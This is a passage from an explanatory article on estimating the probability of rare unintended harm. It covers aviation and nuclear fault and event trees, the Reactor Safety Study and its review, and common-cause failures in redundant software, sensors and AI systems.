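# Estimating the probability of rare unintended harm from component reliability, behaviour models and restrictions on use

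## What a rare-harm probability says and what it is built from

Rare-harm estimation is the part of risk analysis that deals with accidents too infrequent to count before a system goes into service. British aviation regulators used numerical accident limits in the 1960s, in the safety standard for the supersonic airliner Concorde. Makers of driverless vehicles and of language models (the programs behind chatbots) now face the same problem. Analysts can't wait for the accidents, so they multiply quantities that are easier to estimate: how often a dangerous situation arises, how often the system mishandles it, and how often the mishandling hurts somebody.

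The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on safety terminology in Chinese engineering, cites that definition and separates safety from security. Safety covers faults, design gaps and foreseeable mistakes, which need no attacker, while security assumes an adversary who adapts. This difference affects how the probability is calculated, because past use can help estimate how often accidents happen, but an attacker who finds the one input in a billion that works will send it every time.

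Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, with no ill intent on anyone's part, once in 100 million interactions. A developer who runs a million test interactions before release has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the true rate is ten times worse, the developer still has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing, so the clean test barely separates the two cases. (How many clean tests a given target would need is a calculation of its own, and the number is usually out of reach.)

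Relying on an empty record also gives a developer who wants a low figure a reason to collect little data. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) note in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that a frequentist may put the probability of a never-observed event at zero. A Bayesian, who starts from a prior estimate and updates it, gets a number above zero, though with so few events that number depends mostly on the prior.

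### The product formula

The basic calculation is short:

$$\text{expected harms} = N \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{demand}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{failure})$$

$N$ is the exposure, counted here in demands, which are occasions when the system must act correctly to avoid harm. The vertical bar means "given that", so the other two factors are conditional probabilities, each the probability of one event once another has happened. For example, the probability of injury given a brake failure might be one in ten on a busy street and almost zero in an empty yard.

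Engineers describe unreliable parts in two ways. A failure rate counts failures per unit of time, so a pump that breaks once in 100,000 running hours on average has a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. A probability of failure on demand applies to equipment that must work when needed, so a smoke alarm that stays silent in one fire out of a thousand has a probability of 10⁻³. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of safety design and argument patterns, connects the two through availability, the probability that a repairable system is operational at a given time. The probability of failure on demand is one minus the availability.

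Multiplying a part's failure rate by the time during which it could have failed unnoticed gives a probability, which is accurate as long as it is small. An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on certifying airliners, gives an example. A hidden fault with a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, in a part that mechanics check every 1,000 hours, has a probability of 4 × 10⁻³. A second fault, with a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour over a 2.5-hour flight, has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The probability of both faults is the product, 10⁻⁹ per flight.

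That last multiplication requires independence. Two events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other, and only then does $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B)$. Failures of two smoke alarms may be nearly independent if the alarms have separate batteries, but not if they share a fuse. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

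*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems statistically, considers a detector that recognises people on railway tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999%, so it misses at most one person in a million. A separate risk analysis supplies the number of people to expect over a given number of operating hours. Suppose that the trains on a network meet 5,000 people on the tracks each year, and that half of those the detector misses fail to get clear in time (both figures are invented). The expected number of collisions is then at most 5,000 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 = 0.0025 a year, or one in 400 years. The one-in-a-million figure applies only to people in the expected operating environment, and the detector's miss rate on a line with more fog is unknown.

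Designers often use the formula to work backwards from a limit on harm. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on long-term space settlements, dangerous events of one kind begin 0.1 times a year, and the designers allow them to cause 10⁻⁴ harms a year. Dividing the allowed rate of harm by the rate of events gives a maximum probability of 10⁻³ that the crew fails to restore the service once an event has begun. The paper counts harm only where repair takes longer than the settlement can last on its reserves, so bigger reserves lower the probability of harm, as better parts do.

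"Failure" in the formula has to be read broadly, because the detector may miss a person even when none of its parts is broken. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers this kind of risk, which comes from the limits of what the system can do.

### Units, and how small probabilities accumulate

A probability of "one in 100 million" is meaningless without a unit, such as per interaction, per user, per hour or per year. For the same system, the probabilities in these units can differ by many powers of ten.

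Let $p$ be the probability that one interaction causes harm. The probability that it causes none is $1 - p$. If the interactions are independent and all carry the same $p$, the probability that $n$ of them in a row cause no harm is $(1 - p)^n$, and so

$$P(\text{at least one harm}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. With $p = 10^{-8}$ and $n = 10^8$, the product $np$ is 1 and the result is $1 - e^{-1}$, about 63%. People often expect 100% here. One harm is the average over many such runs, and in about 37% of them there is no harm at all, while others have two or three.

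| Interactions, each with probability 10⁻⁸ | Expected harms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 300 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

When $np$ is well below 1, the chance of at least one harm is almost equal to $np$, so people who work with rare events tend to use this product instead of the formula with the exponent.

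Gasiola and colleagues make the legal version of this point. The probability that a particular AI interaction causes harm is nearly always low, but the probability that some interaction causes harm during the year accumulates across users and time, and can be high. They compare this to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which could refer to the whole day or to each minute of it. A company allowed to define the event itself can choose a definition that puts its product in a lower risk class. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and recommend asking for estimates under several definitions. For the chatbot above, a user with 1,000 interactions a year runs a yearly risk of about one in 100,000, while an operator that serves 100 million interactions a year has a 63% chance of harming someone in that year.

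The exponent also depends on the assumption that harms occur independently. Suppose they instead come in batches of ten because each batch is caused by one bad software update. The expected number over 100 million interactions is still one, but the chance of at least one harm falls from 63% to about 10%, and a year with any harm has at least ten injuries.

The choice of denominator can decide whether a design passes. The FAA normally divides the probability of a failure condition on a typical flight by the length of that flight in hours. If the failure matters only in one phase, such as landing, the manufacturer must instead divide by one hour, however long the flight is. Suppose a landing failure has a probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight on a ten-hour route. Averaged over the flight, that is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit for the worst accidents. Under the FAA's rule for single-phase failures,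 it is 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is ten times the limit.

### Where the factors come from

The formula uses the reliability of components, a statistical model of how the system behaves, and the operator's restrictions on its use. European law on driverless vehicles has a separate term for each of these. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. Operational safety concerns hazards that arise with no fault in the system, such as a missed detection, fog or a passenger's foreseeable mistake. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, including place, time of day and type of road, for which the manufacturer designed the system.

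Component reliability gives the probability that a sensor, filter or human check will not work when needed. Engineers combine these probabilities using fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures that could cause it. For a mechanical system with a long service record, this may be most of the calculation.

Component reliability is a much smaller part of the estimate for an AI system, because the hardware can work perfectly while the system gives the wrong answer. The analyst needs a statistical model that combines the operational profile (how often each kind of input occurs in use) with the probability of a harmful response to each kind. Both are hard to obtain before release. In *Data-Centric Governance*, McGregor and Hostetler (2023) describe a "data paradox" in which nobody can assess reliability without data that represent real use, but the obvious source of such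 data is a system already in use. They propose releasing the system within a tightly restricted scope and widening that scope as data come in.

Restrictions can act on every factor in the product formula. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) illustrates how with a similar but looser "risk equation", hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The multiplication signs indicate only that the terms interact, so the equation can't be used to compute a probability, but its examples also apply to the product formula. Building a chemical plant far from housing reduces exposure, and driving more slowly reduces the hazard.

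EU rules for driverless vehicles contain limits of both kinds. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to use a small-series scheme that allows up to 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year, which also limits how much driving an undiscovered flaw can affect. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts that cap first for cars that park themselves, so exposure can grow a great deal, but it limits those cars to 30 km/h while parking. The speed limit reduces the last factor, because a slow car that fails to detect someone has more time to stop and does less damage if it doesn't.

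### How small the targets are

The best-known limits come from aviation. The FAA classifies failure conditions by their worst effect and, for each class, sets an upper limit on a condition's average probability per flight hour. The limit is about 10⁻⁵ for major conditions, which may involve injuries; 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones, which can kill or seriously injure a small number of people; and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones, which involve multiple fatalities and usually the loss of the aircraft. A probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour corresponds to an average of one occurrence in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

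The 10⁻⁹ limit comes from a rough calculation, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That gave 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system causes together. When the regulators came to certify Concorde, they found it impractical to check this total, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. That assumption makes the limit for each condition 100 times lower than the limit for all of them together. The 10⁻⁹ limit has nonetheless lasted, and according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, Europe's aviation regulator plans to apply it to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas.

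The FAA says that these probability limits are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It also accepts results up to about three times the limit, since data on component failures are seldom precise. The limit applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. If a fleet flies 50 million hours over its lifetime, a single condition at 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 5% chance of occurring. A hundred such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would produce five catastrophes on average.

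The EU's 2022 regulation for driverless vehicles instead sets a relative target, under which risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. Calculating a numerical limit requires the accident rate of human drivers under the same conditions. If they injured someone once per million kilometres (an invented figure), the limit would be 10⁻⁶ per kilometre, or 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour at an average of 30 km/h. This is not comparable with the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹, which is 30,000 times lower, because the road figure covers every injury from every cause, while the aviation figure covers only one of an assumed hundred ways of losing an aircraft.

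## From component failure rates to a system failure probability

A reactor that has never melted down has no record of meltdowns, but pumps and valves have failed many times in that reactor and in other plants. Engineers use these failures to calculate how often enough components would fail at the same time to cause harm.

### Failure over time

The simplest model gives a part a constant failure rate, $\lambda$, which means that an old part is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. The part survives for $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so

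$$P(\text{failure within } t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

For a pump with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the formula gives a 1.98% chance of failure within 2,000 hours. The shortcut of multiplying the rate by the time gives 2%.

An emergency pump stands idle until it has to work, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test. If mechanics test the pump every 2,000 hours, or about every twelve weeks, the probability of a hidden fault rises from zero just after one test to 2% just before the next. The average, about 1%, is the pump's probability of failure on demand if emergencies come at random times. The FAA's example of a hidden fault used the probability at the end of the interval, which is double the average. Testing twice as often halves the average.

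Few parts keep a constant rate all their lives. Reliability engineers draw the typical history as a "bathtub curve": manufacturing flaws cause many early failures, a long flat stretch follows, and wear pushes the rate up again at the end. The Weibull function can represent each stretch:

$$h(t) = \alpha\lambda(\lambda t)^{\alpha - 1}$$

Here $h(t)$ is the failure rate at age $t$. It is constant when $\alpha$ is 1, falls with age when $\alpha$ is below 1 and rises with age when $\alpha$ is above 1.

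Failure rates can differ greatly between new and old cars. In *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023) calculated defect rates from German roadworthiness inspections. The rate for steering defects was 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour in cars under three years old and 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ in cars over nine, so applying the new-car rate to an old fleet would underestimate defects by a factor of about 14. These rates are per hour of the car's age, including time parked. For a car driven one hour a day, the rate per hour of driving would be 24 times higher.

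### A small fault tree

Suppose a reactor's emergency cooling system draws water from a tank through a single valve and sends it down two lines, A and B, either of which can cool the reactor alone. Each line has a pump and a generator to power the pump. In the fault tree, logic gates link the unwanted outcome, "no cooling water", to its causes. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it does.

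Line A fails if its pump OR its generator fails. Both lines fail if line A AND line B fail. No water reaches the reactor if the valve fails OR both lines fail. Let each pump fail on 1% of demands, as above, each generator on 2% and the valve on one in 10,000 (the last two figures are invented). If all these failures are independent, then

$$P(\text{one line fails}) = 1 - 0.99 \times 0.98 = 0.0298$$

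$$P(\text{both lines fail}) = 0.0298^2 \approx 8.9 \times 10^{-4}$$

$$P(\text{no water}) = 1 - (1 - 8.9 \times 10^{-4})(1 - 10^{-4}) \approx 9.9 \times 10^{-4}$$

or about one in 1,000.

The same answer comes from the tree's minimal cut sets. A cut set is any group of failures that together produce the outcome, and it is minimal if the outcome would not follow with any one of them taken away. The valve and both pumps form a cut set but not a minimal one, because the valve alone is enough. This tree has five:

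| Minimal cut set | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Valve | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10% |
| Pump A, pump B | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10% |
| Pump A, generator B | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 20% |
| Generator A, pump B | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 20% |
| Generator A, generator B | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 40% |

The probabilities add up to 1.0 × 10⁻³. This is slightly more than the exact figure because the sum counts overlaps (such as all four machines failing at once) several times, but the excess is negligible when the probabilities are small.

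Engineers often care more about the last column than about the total. Halving the generators' failure probability would cut the total to 5 × 10⁻⁴, whereas halving the valve's would cut it only to 9.5 × 10⁻⁴. The table's figures hold only if the components fail independently. If both generators draw on one fuel tank, and the fuel is bad on one demand in 200, this common-cause failure adds nearly 5 × 10⁻³, about five times the contribution of everything else in the tree.

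### A small event tree

An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event and branches at each safety system, according to whether that system works. Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, gives the rupture of a pipe connected to the reactor vessel as an example of an initiating event.

Suppose that such a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The first branch is the emergency cooling, which fails with the probability of 10⁻³ from the fault tree. The core melts if the cooling fails and stays intact otherwise. After a melt, the next branch is the containment building, which fails early in one melt out of ten (another invented figure). The path on which the cooling fails but the building does not fail early has a frequency of 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 0.9 = 9 × 10⁻⁷ a year, and the path on which both fail has a frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year. Core melts from broken pipes therefore happen once in a million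 years, and one in ten of them releases a lot of radioactivity. A full study does this for every initiating event on its list and adds the results.

This is the product formula again, with the fault tree supplying the probability of failure on demand. Each factor has to be conditional on the earlier events in the path. For example, if steam from the broken pipe can disable a generator, a failure rate from routine tests in a dry room would be wrong for the tree.

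### Where the component numbers come from

The best source for a component's failure rate is a service record for many identical parts used in similar conditions. Without one, analysts run tests, borrow figures from similar equipment, or ask experts.

Failure probabilities taken from earlier work can have a weak basis. Richter and colleagues checked the sources of those used in an earlier fault tree for driverless cars. The radar figure went back to a 1954 publication. The figures for the camera and the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) came from a source that itself described them as arbitrary. Other researchers had since turned these probabilities into hourly rates by assuming that they covered ten years. Car manufacturers seldom publish their own test data, so an analyst outside the industry may have nothing better, but a fault tree will produce a system failure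 probability even if its inputs are made up.

Experts find it much harder to estimate the probability of a whole accident than the failure rate of a single valve. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of the worst reactor accident it could imagine, which would kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission polled experts and put the probability in the range of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. It admitted that nobody knew the real figure or ever would.

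### The Reactor Safety Study

Fifteen years later the commission tried to calculate the probability instead. Aircraft and space engineers had by then developed fault trees, and officials hoped the new method would prove to the public that reactors were safe, according to the agency's historian in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, took over the regulation of reactors in 1975.) Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, directed the work, which took 60 people three years. The resulting report, NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is also known by its document number, WASH-1400.

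Rasmussen's team examined two reactors, one of each of the main American types. They used event trees to identify thousands of possible accident paths. For each safety system on a path, they built a fault tree, using data on pumps, pipes and valves and estimates of how often operators and maintenance crews make mistakes. They then combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data, producing 140,000 combinations, to calculate deaths and damage.

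The study estimated the probability of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year across 100 reactors. The uncertainty was a factor of five in either direction, giving a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000 per reactor per year. The study predicted that most melts would harm few people or none. It estimated the probability of an accident that killed ten or more people soon afterwards at one in three million per reactor per year, which implies that about one melt in 150 would be that bad.

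No core had melted in about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation, but that record was far too short to support such figures, so the rest of the evidence had to come from fault trees and component data.

The executive summary put the chance that any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people at one in a million per year, the same as the chance that a meteor would. Supporters of nuclear power seized on this. Reporters on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* said it had even helped to secure government-subsidised insurance for reactors.

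### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the calculations so fiercely that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) accepted the method. They called fault trees and event trees "just an implementation of logic" and wanted the NRC to use them more. They also accepted expert judgement about single steps, pointing out that the final betting odds on racehorses match the results remarkably well over time. Nobody on Rasmussen's team had guessed the probability of a core melt as a whole. The reviewers worried more about steps that no expert had seen happen, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting.

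The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The study had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which raised the figure, and had handled common-cause failures badly, which probably lowered it. The reviewers were certain that a factor of five greatly understated the uncertainty, but they declined to offer a replacement.

One calculation shows why they were so sure. The team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail together. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 10⁻¹². If one rod failure in a hundred causes the other two to fail, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The team believed neither extreme, so it took the square root of their product, which is 10⁻⁹. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness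 of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same two figures is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher, and there was no good reason to prefer either kind of average.

Lewis and colleagues preferred to estimate the failure probability of the whole shutdown system from an actual failure, which a test had found at a reactor in Germany built to an American design. One failure in 659 reactor-years is a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻³ a year, and with monthly tests a hidden fault lasts two weeks on average. The probability that the system is out of action when needed is therefore about 1.5 × 10⁻³ × 2/52, or 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is four to five times the study's figure. A single failure is weak evidence, but this calculation is easy to check, whereas Lewis and colleagues complained that they could hardly follow the study's calculations.

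The study had also extended its results from two reactors to about a hundred. One of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that reduced the calculated probability of a melt after one kind of emergency by a factor of ten. Many of the other reactors did not have that device in 1975.

Widening the error bars raises the expected number of melts, even if the central estimate stays the same. The study reported medians and described its uncertainty with log-normal distributions, which have a long tail of high values. The expected number of melts depends on the mean, which this tail pulls above the median. If the factor of five marks a 90% range, the mean is 1.6 times the median. If the factor should have been 30, the mean is 8.5 times the median.

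No tree can include every accident, so Lewis and colleagues asked only that the omitted accidents contribute little. They were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little as the study claimed. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than the operating record alone could show.

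### The later record

The NRC accepted the review and disowned the executive summary. Two months later, in 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted in the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At the study's estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in the 659 reactor-years the reviewers had counted was about 3%. At the top of the study's range, it was 15%.

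A rate calculated just after an accident is likely to be too high, though, because the accident determined when the calculation was made. American reactors have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with only that one melt, while the study's central figure predicts about 0.2. The observed rate is near the pessimistic end of the study's range, but a single event is compatible with any rate from roughly one in 160,000 reactor-years to one in 700. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which was friendly to the industry, had argued that the study's results were most likely too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by less than a factor of four. Half a century of American operation has not settled whether the results were too optimistic or too pessimistic. Abroad, three reactors of one of the two types in the study melted at Fukushima in 2011 after an earthquake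 and a tsunami, which gives some weight to the reviewers' doubts about earthquakes.

The study did better at ranking the dangers. It had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as major contributors, and both occurred at Three Mile Island. The year before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding. The study also found that a faulty valve arrangement was the largest contributor to the probability of a melt in one of the reactors it analysed, and operators of similar plants soon dealt with it. Errors that affect all the paths alike can leave a ranking unchanged, but they make a comparison with a limit such as 10⁻⁹ per hour unreliable.

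### When a component is learned

All of these trees start from a list of parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that analysts have no such list for a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. An analyst can divide a power grid into generators, lines, transformers and breakers, look at how they connect, and combine their failure rates. Conventional software can similarly be divided into modules. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have not yet found parts to which an analyst could assign failure rates.

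Wisakanto and colleagues add that a network's logic changes with further training and new releases, and that an AI system can find ways to fail that are missing from the analysts' diagrams. They therefore use judgement to place each risk in a broad band instead of calculating a point probability. Their second point is the completeness problem that concerned the Lewis group, and it is worse for AI systems because, unlike pumps, they can search for ways around a safeguard.

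Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) stress in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that language models can fail in ways that hide the error. A wrong answer may look just like a right one, whereas a broken pump stops delivering water.

A different objection is to the fault tree itself. Gorman and Payne (2019), of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, discuss crewless ships in *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*. They argue that fault trees assume the probability of a failure can be separated from its severity, which is generally not true of autonomous systems.

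Suppose a ship meets one vessel in ten in fog. It misses 1% of vessels in fog and 0.1% in clear weather, and a miss leads to a collision half the time in fog but only one time in 20 in clear weather. The collision probability per encounter is

$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.001 \times 0.05 \approx 5.5 \times 10^{-4}$$

An analyst who averages the two factors separately gets a miss rate of 0.0019 and a collision probability of 0.095. Their product is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, about a third of the correct value, because misses are most common in the conditions where they are most likely to cause a collision. The product formula avoids this error because its last factor is the probability of a collision given a miss, which is 0.29 here. Gorman and Payne recommend assessing probability and severity under each operating condition and weighting the results.

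Gorman and Payne's argument about feedback is harder to answer. A ship that detects a fault can slow down or switch to another sensor, which changes both the harm and the chance of further faults. A fixed diagram cannot show how long the recovery takes. Dynamic fault trees, which let the probabilities change over time, solve some of this. Gorman and Payne also concede that ordinary fault trees are often adequate, and that engineers can assess most hazards of a ship's subsystems without modelling the whole ship.

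### The network as one component

An analyst does not have to divide the network in order to use a fault tree. Jackson and colleagues point out that most risk models cover the whole AI system, with its tools and interfaces, and not the model alone. Sensors, filters, permissions and human checks are separate parts with failure rates of their own. The network can go into the tree as one more part, with an error rate that somebody has measured, just as the railway detector went into the product formula with its one miss in a million. (How to measure such a rate when errors are rare is a separate problem.)

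This works, but it can leave almost all of the risk in one component. Richter and colleagues tabulated the times in 2021 when self-driving test cars in California handed control to the human driver, or the driver took it. They list 708 cases under object detection and one under sensor failure, so better sensor hardware would barely have changed the total. In 645 of the 708, the driver intervened rather than the system, which fits the point about hidden errors.

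The measured error rate also has to be in the right unit. For a system that detects pedestrians with a camera and a lidar, Richter and colleagues calculated 0.114 failures per hour from an accuracy of 99.16% over 8,000 video frames, or 267 seconds. They treated 99.16% as the probability of running for the whole 267 seconds without a failure. If the accuracy is instead the share of frames the system got right, the system made about 67 errors in that time, or roughly 900 an hour, which is about 8,000 times as many. Neither figure is the rate of dangerous misses, because one bad frame hardly matters if the next is correct, while a pedestrian who stays undetected for two seconds may be hit. A usable rate would be the number of missed pedestrians per pedestrian encountered.

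A filter or a human check reduces the risk only if it catches the mistakes the network makes. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one medical question in 10,000, a filter misses one dangerous answer in 20, and a nurse who reads the answers misses one in ten. Combining the three with an AND gate gives a probability of 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per question that a dangerous answer gets through. However, the filter's developer probably measured its miss rate on obviously dangerous text. If the filter misses half of the plausible-looking mistakes that this chatbot makes, the probability is 5 × 10⁻⁶, even though every component figure was correct for the test that produced it.

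## When components fail together

Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands will both fail once in a million, but only if the failure of one leaves the odds of the other unchanged. The rule that always holds is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the backup's failure probability once the main component has failed. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 demands, so that independence would give one joint failure in a million. If a flood or a bad software update disables the backup in one of every ten cases where the main component fails, the pair fails once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times more often. Each safeguard still fails once in 1,000 demands, so tests of either one alone would show nothing wrong.

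### The beta-factor model

Karl Fleming, an American nuclear engineer, proposed a simple correction in 1974. His beta-factor model assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that also disable its backup, and that the rest are independent. For two identical components with failure probability $p$,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \left[(1 - \beta)p\right]^2$$

The first term shrinks in proportion to $p$ and the second in proportion to $p^2$, so the first is larger once β is greater than $p$.

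| β | Pair fails, if each part fails once in 1,000 demands | Pair fails, if each part fails once in 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

At a β of 10%, independent failures contribute less than 1% of the total, so making each part ten times more reliable improves the pair tenfold, not a hundredfold. A third identical part adds almost nothing, because in this model the shared cause disables it too.

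Joint failures are rare, so engineers seldom have enough data to measure β. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, provides a checklist covering matters such as physical separation and staff training, and the score gives a β between 0.5% and 10%. A backup can therefore reduce the failure probability by a factor of 10 to 200, and engineers choose the factor largely by checklist. The control-rod figure in the Reactor Safety Study had the same weakness, because the team's pessimistic case in effect assumed a β of 1%.

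### Programs written separately

A second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the first, so it doesn't protect against them. Software engineers hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write several versions from one specification and using the majority result.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

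Six of the versions never failed, and the average version failed on only about 700 of the million inputs. If the versions failed independently at those rates, two or more would fail together on about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson found 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight versions failed.

The published counts also imply a rough β. When one version failed, another version picked at random failed on the same input nearly 2% of the time, compared with an average failure rate of 0.07%. Averaged over every possible group of three versions, majority voting gave the wrong answer on 37 inputs in a million. That is 19 times better than a single version, but if failures had been independent, the figure would have been about one. The programmers were students and all worked on one problem, so the 2% does not carry over to other software, but the experiment still shows that separate teams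 do not guarantee independent failures.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee (1985) had already explained how this could happen in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a newly written version fails on input $x$. A version's overall failure probability is the average of $\theta$ over all inputs, written $E[\theta]$. Two versions written with no contact between the teams both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$, and averaging that over all inputs gives

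$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the versions fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, even though no team influenced another. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. A single version then fails once in 10,000 inputs. Multiplying the rates for two versions gives one joint failure in 100 million inputs, but the true rate is 10⁻³ × 0.1² = 10⁻⁵, a thousand times higher.

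In *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller (1989) showed that joint failures can be rarer than independence predicts if two teams use different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative because the inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for the other.

### Mobileye's case for separate sensors

Giving components different sensors is an obvious way to make different inputs hard for each of them. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, relied on this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) to argue that a very low accident rate can be tested. They aim for a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour that the car causes an accident through its own error. Checking this directly would take more than a billion hours of recorded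 driving, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars.

They propose building three sensing subsystems on different technologies, testing each one separately, and having the car follow the majority on whether a situation is dangerous. They do not assume full independence. They require only that two subsystems make the same kind of mistake together at most $c$ times as often as independence would predict:

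$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le c \, P(A) \, P(B)$$

Suppose each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most $p$. The majority misses it only if at least two subsystems do, and there are three possible pairs, so the probability is at most $3cp^2$. The same bound applies to false alarms, which are dangerous at speed because they make the car brake hard for no reason, so the total is at most $6cp^2$. With $p = 10^{-5}$ and $c = 1$, the total is at most $6 \times 10^{-10}$, which meets the target. The paper concludes that around $10^5$ test examples can replace $10^9$.

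Approximate independence is a strict condition at such small probabilities. With $p = 10^{-5}$, meeting the target requires a $c$ of no more than about 1.7, so when one subsystem misses a danger, a second may also miss it in at most one case out of 60,000. A β of 1%, which would be respectable for hardware, corresponds to a $c$ of about 1,000 and raises the bound to 600 times the target.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the condition on physical grounds. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects in fog whereas lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there, which the calculation counts as different mistakes. These differences are a good reason to expect fewer shared failures than among 27 programs that all read the same data. However, the argument covers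 only the causes they thought of. It doesn't rule out a shared failure when, for example, a small child lying on the road gives every sensor little to detect.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, examined the independence assumption directly. If the errors of two subsystems have a correlation of $\rho$ (0 for no linear relationship, 1 for errors that always coincide), then for small $p$

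$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \rho p + p^2$$

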